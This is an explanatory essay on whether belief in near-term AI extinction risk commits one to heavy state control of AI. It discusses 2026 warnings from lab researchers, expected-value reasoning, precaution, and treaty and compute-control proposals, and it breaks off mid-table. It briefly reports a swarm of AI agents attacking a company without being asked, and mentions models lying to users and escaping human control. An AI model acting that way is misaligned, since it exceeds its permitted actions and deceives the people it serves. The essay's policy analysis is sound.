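# Does belief in near-term AI extinction risk commit one to heavy state regulation?

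## The claim and the terms it uses

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans. Some people who build AI think this probability is substantial within the next ten years or so, while others in and around the field think it is negligible. People also disagree about whether someone who believes in near-term extinction risk must want the state to license, own or forbid the most capable AI systems, perhaps under a treaty like those on nuclear weapons.

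### The warnings of September 2026

Both arguments reached a wide audience in September 2026. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability.

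*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out Coxon's case that the companies' safety work is too weak for the pressure around it, though he did not call it a sham. He argued that researchers see the hazard but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. That last point is political, but it leaves open who else should decide. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) adds that Coxon was hopeful about agreements among American labs to slow down together. Such agreements would fall short of state control.

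Colleagues who had stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports Marks saying that companies build AI anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

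Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been doing more and more of the work of building the next AI. This loop, known as recursive self-improvement, could advance AI faster than anyone could understand or control. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a catastrophe but far short of extinction, a difference that people who cite the essay as an extinction warning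 tend to overlook.

The essay asks more of companies than of governments. It says that companies building frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time, should give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately. The essay also says that companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Amodei asks governments to require the other frontier companies to give evaluators the same access, to give legal support to forms of coordination that the law now makes difficult, and to seek an understanding with authoritarian states, as far as anyone can verify their compliance. He specifies that "pacing" does not mean halting the training of models.

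Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, according to a timeline in Mok (2026), *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Critics looked at who would gain, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, a ruse. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further towards legislation and proposed binding rules on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and the speed of self-improvement. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get there first.

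Employees at several labs had already made a more modest request. In a July letter with 1,224 signatories, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but not for the slowdown itself. Seriously worried people inside the industry have made quite mild requests of the state, and observers interpret that in opposite ways.

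### Two inferences

The direct inference is that because AI may soon cause human extinction, heavy state control of AI is required. The reverse inference is that because no such control exists, either the risk is not real or the people who warn of it do not believe in it.

People who campaign for a ban or a treaty tend to use the direct inference. The reverse inference appeals to opponents of regulation and to people who suspect the companies of advertising their own importance. US Vice President JD Vance's complaint in Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) relies on something close to the reverse inference. By contrast, TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump simply called the fear a hoax. Coxon evidently expected the suspicion of self-promotion, since his second post insisted that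 the builders' fear "is not a marketing stunt".

Karpf (2026) gives a milder version in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but complains that it comes second to Amodei's commercial ambitions. He points to Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, writing that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public."

The two inferences rest on different links between danger and control. The direct inference depends on the claim that governments should impose heavy control if the danger is real. The reverse inference depends on the claim that they would already have done so if the danger were real, or if people believed in it. This second link relies on the proportionality claim, which is that policy grows stricter as perceived danger grows. Someone who thinks governments should act on a danger but expects them to fail to do so has no reason to doubt the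 danger when no law appears.

The reverse inference also has two possible conclusions, one about whether the risk is real and the other about whether Hubinger believes his own figure. They need different evidence, because Hubinger could be sincere and still be wrong. Whether the risk is real depends on the machines and the people who run them.

### What a probability of extinction is

A figure such as Hubinger's is a personal probability, which measures how strongly someone expects an event given their evidence. It can't be a rate calculated from past cases, because there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Personal probabilities must still follow the rules of probability, so anyone who puts extinction at 10% must put survival at 90% and can't give any particular route to extinction more than 10%.

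Some people arrive at these figures by starting from a general impression and adjusting it as news comes in. Others break the event into steps and multiply the probabilities. In a hypothetical example, someone might estimate a 50% chance that AI surpasses humans in most respects within ten years, a 40% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that loss of control ends in everyone's death. The product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. If the middle figure were 10%, the product would be 2.5%, so two people who agree about the speed of the technology can still differ by a factor of four.

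The breakdown helps show where people disagree. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence bears on the middle step. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, mainly disputes the last. He expects any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value humanity's survival, and he expects people to have other, friendly AIs to fight back with. Both men's figures are judgments rather than measurements, so each is only as good as the reasons for it. Many alignment researchers reject outright Franzen's first reason, that intelligence brings benevolence.

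Survey estimates are still judgments. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance to AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about such an outcome caused by humans losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%. The second question describes a narrower event than the first, so its probability should have been no higher. Random differences between groups of respondents may explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures. Nolan notes that the 10% is close to Hubinger's number, but the two are less comparable than they look, because the survey counted outcomes other than extinction and set no ten-year limit.

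Polls of the public are even further removed from the claim. Franzen reports that 64% of about 2,300 respondents to a September 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The 64% is a share of respondents, not a probability of extinction. "Eventually" also covers a longer period than "within ten years", and a threat to survival might not lead to extinction. Critics have also accused the firm of asking leading questions in its AI polling.

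Mok argues that the experts' percentages, which seem arbitrary and cover possibly arbitrary periods, mostly reinforce what people already thought. He may well be right about persuasion, but the percentages are still informative. Someone who puts the risk at 10% holds a different view from someone who puts it at one in ten thousand, and others can ask whether each acts accordingly.

People who give a single figure usually don't state what they expect governments and companies to do, which is a more awkward problem for policy. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of dice, because the choices of those who build and govern it change the odds. If he is right, "more than 10%" already includes a guess about future laws, treaties and corporate caution, but it doesn't show how much any one of them would lower the figure.

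### The 2023 statement

The best-known public declaration of extinction risk predates the September dispute. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did many academic researchers.

The sentence names a priority but no policy. It is short enough that people who agreed about the danger but little else could sign it. Signing it therefore doesn't commit anyone to a licence, a ban or a treaty. Ranking AI with nuclear weapons and pandemics doesn't settle the policy either, because states handle those two differently and the sentence doesn't specify which approach to take with AI. States deal with nuclear weapons largely through treaties, inspection and secrecy, and with pandemics largely through disease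 surveillance, vaccines and hospitals.

### Degrees of state control

"Regulation" covers measures that differ enormously in what they take out of a company's hands. In rising order of strictness:

1. Existing law and liability. Courts and regulators apply general rules on negligence, product safety and consumer protection, mostly after harm has occurred. The lawsuits over loss of control that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* are an example. Liability has an obvious gap at the extreme, since after an extinction nobody is left to sue. It can only deter companies by way of the smaller harms that come first. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

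2. Disclosure duties. Companies must report what they know about the dangers of their models but remain free to build them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, for example, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

3. Mandatory testing. Developers must let someone examine their systems and must cooperate with the examination. Amodei's embedded evaluators would fall under this heading if governments required them of every frontier company. Karpf thinks the legal compulsion is what matters: supervisors sit inside banks because the government puts them there, and evaluators whom a company invites can end up depending on it.

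4. Licensing. A developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. The United States came close in June 2026, when, by the account of Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI*, the government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

5. State ownership. The government itself holds the technology, or the materials it depends on. The US Congress did this in another field with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the federal government the owner of fissionable material.

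6. Moratorium under treaty. States bind each other to halt the building of AI systems above a stated level of capability or computing power, with inspection and penalties. No such treaty is in force. The deal between the United States and China that Salib (2026) proposes in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* is a milder relative: it would set a mutual pace, and Salib thinks Washington must threaten to throttle China's progress to get it, because China will not agree to stay permanently in second place.

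State control counts as heavy from licensing upwards, where the state decides whether a company may build and release a model. Under the first three measures the company still decides, and the state attaches costs, publicity or an examination to that decision. A national ban is also heavy, with or without a treaty. A TechSpot headline from September 2026 described one such proposal, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, with prison terms of up to 20 years for developers.

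The line is not perfectly sharp. A mandatory test is in effect a licence if models that fail it may not be sold. Amodei's legal speed limit on self-improvement is also hard to classify, because it would forbid a rate of progress rather than a particular system. International measures are not always heavy. Andersen (2026) reports in *Bygger ni Frankenstein* that when the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for global governance of AI that September, he meant closer cooperation, common standards and ways to catch risks early. Governments could agree to all of that and still let companies make every decision about whether to build. Treaty-backed control, in the sense the nuclear comparison needs, means heavy control that states impose on each other and can check.

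## What a belief about danger can commit a person to

People usually state the direct inference in a few steps. Internet of Bugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, a blog post critical of the warnings, states it this way: the risk of extinction is so great that stopping it should be the top priority, so people must prevent anyone from creating artificial superintelligence, so governments must make it illegal. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) has a shorter version. Its writer thinks there is a real chance of AI killing everyone, and concludes of some protesters who want companies to stop building superintelligence that "if anything, they're underreacting".

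Both versions base the strength of the response on the size of the danger alone, leaving out what the response would achieve. Calling someone's reaction too weak assumes that a stronger one would lower the risk, since even a protester who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to do more of something that doesn't help.

The best-known form of this mistake comes from the British television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister* and is now called the politician's syllogism: we must do something; this is something; therefore we must do this. Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because in the first premise "something" means an act that would deal with the problem, and in the second it means any act at all.

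The direct inference avoids the fallacy if its defenders fill in what the short versions leave out:

1. Without new measures, there is a substantial probability that AI causes human extinction within about ten years.
2. Extinction would be an enormous loss, which people ought to prevent if they can do so at an acceptable cost.
3. Heavy state control would lower the probability of extinction, even counting any new routes to extinction that the control opens up.
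4. No milder measure would do as well, taking costs into account.
5. The costs of control, including new dangers short of extinction, are smaller than the benefit of the lower risk.
6. Governments can introduce and enforce the control in time, and they have the legitimate authority to do so.
7. Therefore governments should impose heavy state control.

Someone can accept the first two premises, even think Hubinger's 10% is too low, and still reject the conclusion by denying any one of the other four. The Internet of Bugs post denies feasibility. It argues that no one could make superintelligence illegal in every jurisdiction able to build it, or verify that such a ban was working, and that some of the people left to build it would not share our values. None of that disputes the danger. Legitimacy is separate from feasibility, since a government might be able to halt AI research by searching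 private homes for computers and still have no right to do so.

Believing that the danger is near-term strengthens some premises of the argument for heavy state regulation and weakens others. A danger within ten years is a reason to hurry, but it also rules out any measure that takes fifteen years to negotiate and makes a hastily designed measure more likely.

Some of the best-known advocates of a halt do argue for the missing premises. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* describes the reasoning of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that safety research is nowhere near able to control a superintelligence, so the only reasonable course is to stop all efforts to build one, if necessary by bombing data centres.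 Their reasoning may be wrong, but it isn't the politician's syllogism, because they argue that milder measures would fail.

Samuel complains that such views combine assumptions, ways of reading evidence, predictions and values into one interlocking story, in which an outsider can easily miss a faulty part. This helps explain why the direct inference seems so natural to people who use it. Someone who learned from the same book that the danger is extreme and that only a halt would work may not notice that a person could believe one without the other.

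### The test in symbols

Let p0 be the probability of extinction without a measure, p1 the probability with it, L the loss if extinction happens, and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if

(p0 − p1) × L > C

and if no alternative offers a larger surplus of benefit over cost. The difference p0 − p1 is the risk reduction. It is negative when the measure makes extinction more likely.

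L and C have to be in the same units, and each harm should be counted only once. The chance that control provokes a war that kills everyone belongs in p1. C covers lesser harms, such as a war that kills millions, delayed medical progress and the abuse of new state powers. It also includes a permanent dictatorship, which some people would count as a very large harm.

The figures people quote in interviews are usually neither p0 nor p1, because they mix in a guess about what governments will do. Yudkowsky makes this complaint about "P(doom)", the field's slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe, in a thread reproduced in the forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. He objects that people with the same number may have wildly different models of how things work, and he would rather have "action-conditional doom", the probability given a particular course of action. He suggests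 asking people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

Commenters on the post found faults in that question too. One asked whether the policy was supposed to come from a treaty, an American regulator, or the top people at the top labs. Another pointed out that every policy leaves some probability of extinction, so "prevent" doesn't specify whether the target is 10%, 1% or 0%. People can avoid both problems by naming a specific measure, saying who would adopt it, and giving the probability of extinction with and without it.

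A quoted figure can differ from p0 by enough to matter. Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 10%, sees a 30% chance that governments will adopt strict control, and expects a 3% risk if they do. The overall figure is a weighted average, so 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × p0 = 10%, and p0 is 13%. A reader who took the 10% as p0 would underestimate this person's reason to want control.

### Three people and eight billion lives

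Take L as 8 billion lives, roughly everyone alive, and consider three imaginary people.

| Person | Risk without control | Risk with control | Expected effect of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 3% | 560 million lives saved |
| Ben | 10% | 11% | 80 million lives lost |
| Carla | 1% | 0.5% | 40 million lives saved |

Ana and Ben give the same estimate of the danger, but Ben expects control to push the work into secret state programmes that would race each other and that no outsider could check. Carla's estimate of the danger is a tenth of Ben's, but she expects control to halve the danger. Leaving costs aside, Carla should support control and Ben should oppose it, which is the opposite of what their estimates of the danger alone would suggest.

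The numbers in the last column are averages over possible futures. In any one future, either everyone dies or (as far as this calculation goes) nobody does, so control never saves exactly 560 million people.

If control delayed new medicines and so caused an expected 50 million deaths, Ana would still favour it, expecting a net 510 million lives saved, but Carla would expect a net loss of 10 million and no longer favour it. To save lives on balance, a measure would have to lower the risk by more than C/L, which is 50 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.6 percentage points. Someone who starts at 1% will find a reduction of that size harder to believe in than someone who starts at 10%, so the size of the perceived danger does matter here.

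Many people think 8 billion is far too low because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. If L is a thousand times larger, Ana's gain becomes 560 billion lives and Ben's loss becomes 80 billion, so Ben has a thousand times more reason to oppose control. Raising the stakes multiplies the benefit of a measure that works and the harm of one that backfires by the same factor, so it doesn't help anyone determine which kind of measure they are considering.

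A larger L does make the harms of control matter less. Carla's 50 million lives lost to delayed medicine would be trivial beside a gain of 40 billion, so she would go back to supporting control. For someone who gives great weight to future generations, then, the case for control depends almost entirely on whether it raises or lowers the risk. Saying that the whole future is at stake is a good answer to Carla's kind of objection, but it doesn't answer Ben's, which is about control's effect on the risk.

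Comparing alternatives can also reverse a verdict. Suppose Ana's strict control would lose an expected 100 million lives, leaving a surplus of 460 million. A milder package that lowers the risk only to 4% and loses 5 million lives has a surplus of 475 million. Ana should prefer the milder package, even though it leaves more risk, because the extra percentage point of risk reduction from strict control would save 80 million lives but lose 95 million. If she doubled L, she should prefer strict control, since that extra point would then save 160 million.

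Ana doesn't need to be sure that control would help. If she thought there was a 60% chance that it would bring the risk to 3% and a 40% chance that it would bring it to Ben's figure of 11%, her p1 would be 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 11%, or 6.2%. Control would still reduce the risk by 3.8 points, which is about 304 million lives in expectation.

Doubt about the inputs is harder to deal with. Like Hubinger's 10%, p0 is a judgment rather than a measurement, and p1 is even less certain because it concerns a policy that may never exist. The difference between them can be smaller than the error in either. It may help to estimate the proportion by which the policy would reduce the risk instead, as Carla does when she expects control to halve it. She can then be badly wrong about the 1% and still be right that control helps.

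### When the probability is very high

A belief that extinction is very likely can commit a person to more by itself than a belief that the risk is lower. Samuel reports that Yudkowsky has put the odds of a superintelligence killing everyone at 99.5%, and that Soares told her his figure was "above 95 percent". Soares also objected to the word "risk", saying that people in a car speeding towards a cliff don't discuss gravity risk but stop the car.

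If p0 is 95%, a measure can raise the probability of extinction by at most 5 percentage points, adding 400 million expected deaths. It could lower the probability by up to 95 points, saving 7.6 billion lives in expectation. If p0 is 10%, a measure can lower the probability by at most 10 points but could in principle raise it by 90.

The higher someone thinks the risk is, the less confident they have to be that a measure will work before supporting it. Suppose a measure halves the risk if it succeeds and adds 5 percentage points if it backfires, and ignore its other downsides. Someone who puts the risk at 95% could gain 47.5 points or lose 5, so they should support the measure if they give it more than about a 10% chance of success. At 10%, the possible gain and loss are both 5 points, so the measure needs better than even odds. At 1%, it needs about a 91% chance. The other downsides also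 matter less to someone who thinks the risk is very high, since a delay in new medicines makes little difference if the world was probably going to end before they arrived.

So Yudkowsky and Soares have less need than Ana to show that a drastic measure is safe, but they still need to show that it would reduce the risk. One commenter on the post about Yudkowsky's thread, who favours a permanent global halt, concedes that if human-level AI turns out to be cheap to build from a few published ideas, "no policy may be sufficient". A person who believed that could put both p0 and p1 at 95% and reasonably refuse to give up anything for control.

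The car comparison is persuasive partly because it includes the missing premises. The driver has a working brake, loses almost nothing by using it, and doesn't need anyone else to agree. Several companies and states are building AI, so the comparison would be closer if many cars were roped together, each with its own driver. Treaty proposals are attempts to get all the drivers to brake together.

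The odds that Samuel reports also depend on the condition in the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It*, since they concern what happens once a superintelligence exists. Someone who accepted Soares's 95% but saw only a 50% chance of anyone building one within ten years would put the near-term extinction risk at 47.5%. That is still alarming, but it leaves much more room for a bad measure to make things worse. Yudkowsky and Soares are at the extreme among prominent figures. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* puts the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, at about 10–20%. At those levels, the probability settles very little without a view of what control would do.

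A moderate estimate of the risk still rules out indifference. A measure that cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would save an expected 800,000 lives, so someone who puts the risk at 10% but doesn't care whether such a measure exists needs to explain why. They have a strong reason to support cheap measures that probably help a little, and to want better evidence about expensive ones.

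### Precaution

Some people would object to all this arithmetic because nobody knows the probabilities. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, a philosophical paper, describes it roughly as the idea that, at least in certain circumstances, decision makers should aim mainly to avoid a potential catastrophe, even if accepting the risk might bring substantial benefits. The best-known wording, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in the United States, calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even where science has not fully established cause and effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a further clause that places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. For AI, that would mean companies have to show their systems are safe before critics have to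 show they are dangerous.

This makes it easier to justify doing something, but it leaves open what to do. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, distinguish four things a "precautionary measure" might mean: not doing the risky thing, making the harm less likely, limiting the harm while the activity goes on, and repairing the damage afterwards. Nobody can repair extinction, but the other three all apply to AI, in forms ranging from a moratorium to ordinary safety testing. Turner and Hartzell also point out that people are supposed to apply the principle when they don't understand the causes of a danger, yet they need to understand them to know which precaution would be effective.

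The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strict version of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that a rule against every activity that might cause harm is "literally paralyzing", because regulating and doing nothing carry risks too. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) makes a narrower proposal, that precautions against the worst case make sense when the worst case is a catastrophe. He gives three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and risk, where people can attach probabilities to the outcomes, differs from uncertainty, where they can't.

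The grounds about human failings are reasons to apply the inequality more carefully, without underrating L or taking a government's reluctance as a sign that C is high. (The point about delay is weaker for a near-term danger, because the politicians who bore the burden of the precaution would be among those it saved.) Uncertainty is a more serious challenge to the inequality. A common rule for choosing without probabilities is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But extinction is possible with or without control, so the two options tie under this rule.

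The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar argument in 2002, which Turner and Hartzell summarise. He found that every version of the principle specifies a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about whether an activity causes it, and a remedy. He criticised the version in which the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require the remedy. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible punishment for unbelief is infinite. Critics reply that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that sort of reason. Similarly, for all anyone knows, the remedy will cause a catastrophe. AI might kill everyone if governments leave it alone, but trying to enforce a ban might start a nuclear war that does the same, so if mere possibility is enough, the principle both requires the ban and forbids it.

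*Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay, quotes a passage in which Manson went further. He argued that a possible catastrophe can't compel us to impose a remedy unless we know that the remedy won't itself be catastrophic. This standard is too strict, since no one could know that about any major policy. Others deny that AI resembles Pascal's case at all, as in the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. Hubinger's 10% is indeed much more than a bare possibility. But anyone who argues from probabilities also has to give one for the remedy, and so needs p0 − p1 again.

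A defender of precaution could still argue that people should make extinction as unlikely as possible, whatever else they lose. Then C doesn't matter, and the only test is whether p1 is below p0. Carla would support control despite the delayed medicines, but Ben would still oppose it. This principle can replace the premise about costs, but not the premise that control works. It also implies, unattractively, that people should accept any sacrifice short of extinction for a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk.

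Reversibility is a better reason for leaning towards caution. If governments halt AI for five years and then learn that it was safe, they can lift the halt and the world has lost five years of progress, but nobody can undo an extinction caused by letting AI continue. This is a stronger reason for temporary measures than for controls that create secret programmes or surveillance powers that governments later refuse to give up.

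### Risks that people have not agreed to

The inequality adds up lives but doesn't account for who puts whom in danger. Many moral philosophers think this matters, because exposing other people to a serious risk of death without their consent wrongs them, even if the expected benefits are greater than the expected harms. Coxon's charge that the companies are "gambling with our lives" is an objection of this kind, since it concerns who chose to take the risk as well as how large the risk is.

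On this view, a belief about danger commits a person quite directly, but mainly to changing their own conduct. An engineer who thinks her company is exposing 8 billion people to a 10% chance of death has a reason to stop helping, even if a rival would carry on in her place and p1 would equal p0. States also routinely enforce duties not to endanger others, for example by forbidding drunk driving whether or not it causes a crash. So it is a fairly short step from thinking this kind of conduct is wrong to supporting some sort of law against it.

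An absolute duty not to put people at risk without their consent would forbid too much, since every driver does this to pedestrians. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that people may impose a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of those exposed. Pedestrians, for example, benefit from ambulances and deliveries. AI companies could say that everyone will benefit from AI in the same way, but a 10% chance of death is around a hundred times the risk Americans face from traffic over a decade. Roughly one American in 9,000 dies on the roads each year, or about 0.1% over ten years.

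The duty also applies to governments, and it counts against some kinds of heavy control more than others. A state that only forbids companies to build superintelligence doesn't put anyone at risk from AI. But if it takes over the technology and keeps building it, the state imposes the risk itself, perhaps in secret, and can't claim the consent of people in other countries who never voted for it. Enforcing a ban by force abroad would have the same problem. Someone who objects to the companies' gamble because nobody agreed to it therefore has a better argument for a moratorium than for state ownership.

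### Giving up the belief instead

Someone who accepts all six premises and still opposes heavy state control is being inconsistent, but the argument doesn't establish which attitude they should change. They could become consistent by supporting control, or by deciding that the danger is smaller than they thought, that control would achieve less, or that its drawbacks are greater.

The philosopher John Broome holds that rationality requires the whole conditional, that if you believe the premises, you accept the conclusion. You can therefore satisfy the requirement by ceasing to believe a premise. If believing the premises were enough to make accepting the conclusion a requirement, someone with a foolish belief would be rationally bound to act on it, when the sensible thing would be to drop it.

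The UnHerd writer noticed that his own view of the danger fitted badly with sneering at the protesters, and concluded that he should be applauding them. Another reader could have responded to the same mismatch by lowering their estimate of the danger.

Both responses are consistent, so the choice between them has to rest on evidence. Disliking licensing is no evidence about whether engineers can control a superintelligence, and someone who lowers p0 for that reason is thinking wishfully, as some opponents of regulation may well do. Raising p1 for the same reason is just as unjustified but harder to detect. Ben may have studied how secret weapons programmes behave, or he may simply dislike governments and have picked 11% to match, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

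## The case for control by treaty

Advocates of a treaty try to supply the premises that short versions of the direct inference leave out. They begin by arguing that the first company to build a superintelligence would expect to keep a large share of the profits, but if it lost control of the system, everyone would die. Its staff and shareholders would be a tiny fraction of the dead, so a company that weighs only their interests may accept a risk that humanity as a whole would refuse. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, a standard reason for governments to intervene.

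Governments usually improve safety rules by learning from accidents, such as plane crashes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that this won't work for AI, because they expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only once systems are so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure. Their argument would be weaker if the failures of today's systems taught engineers how to control stronger ones. Companies can study the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, which everyone survived. Scher and colleagues are sceptical because developers have struggled even with much easier problems, such as stopping current models from lying to users.

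Restraint by one company also achieves little if another carries on. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, a policy paper for that year's AI safety summit in Britain, pointed out that voluntary safety policies let a company drop its commitments if it judged a competitor more dangerous. Countries have the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A government can bind companies on its own territory, but it needs an agreement to bind another state, so this is an argument for a treaty.

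That last step doesn't quite follow, because a country can also close its market to foreign companies that don't comply. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute to that September's UN debates, asks every country to do this, license AI systems and halt recursive self-improvement. Closing a market puts strong pressure on a company that sells abroad, but much less on a military project.

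### What the proposals would require

Most treaty drafters want to control computing power. Companies train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than software. The drafters measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations).

Yudkowsky and Soares published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on their book's website and described it as illustrative. Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, released a fuller draft in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so companies could keep using models of that size but couldn't train new ones. The draft would also move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into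 monitored buildings, and restrict research into more efficient training methods.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes a new technical body that would track the chips and could pause any training run it found alarming. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run, and any member could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site. A council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would sit above the technical body and decide unanimously. Penalties would start with sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. The halt would begin with the agreement, without waiting for a warning sign, and last until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

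The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed in TIME in late 2024, would let AI development continue for now. Member countries, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Their public AI safety institutes would decide when that point had been reached. A company could still train a more capable general model if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which the article describes as the safety threshold for nuclear reactors.

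That threshold is one chance in 50,000 each year. Ten models at the limit for ten years would add up to a risk of about 0.2%, far below Hubinger's 10%. But the comparison with reactors understates what is at stake with AI, since a reactor accident doesn't kill everyone. If loss of control meant extinction, a single model at the limit would cause an expected 160,000 deaths a year. Companies would also find it hard to show that they met the threshold. Reactor engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for a superhuman AI. Lenient regulators might therefore accept figures that mean very little, and strict ones might approve nothing, in which case the conditional treaty would work much like MIRI's halt.

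Miotti and Wasil proposed an international laboratory called MAGIC, which would be the only organisation allowed to train models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies working below that cap but above a lower "danger threshold" would have to prove to a regulator that the extinction risk was acceptably low, though Miotti and Wasil conceded that experts didn't know how to prove this. Governments would also set up a "kill switch", a procedure for ordering companies and data centres to stop a training run or withdraw a model, and would practise using it every few months. Inspectors' findings could trigger a halt at any time. MAGIC would continue frontier research, so the plan depends on the states that run it being more careful than companies.

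Officials have endorsed much less. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland, 22 leaders and ministers asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. No American or Chinese leader signed it. The Sanders bill in the US Congress would go further. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place and make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

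### The trust dilemma

Whether rival states would keep such a treaty depends on what each could gain by cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the choice facing the United States and China as a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, but race if the other races. The table gives one country's payoffs in made-up numbers, where higher is better.

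| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Suppose a country thinks there is a probability p that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 3p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding back is better whenever p is above 50%.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 1 + 4p, always 1 more than holding back. Each country does better by racing whatever it expects from the other, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

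| Chance that the other holds back | Value of holding back | Value of racing, if racing alone pays 3 | Value of racing, if racing alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
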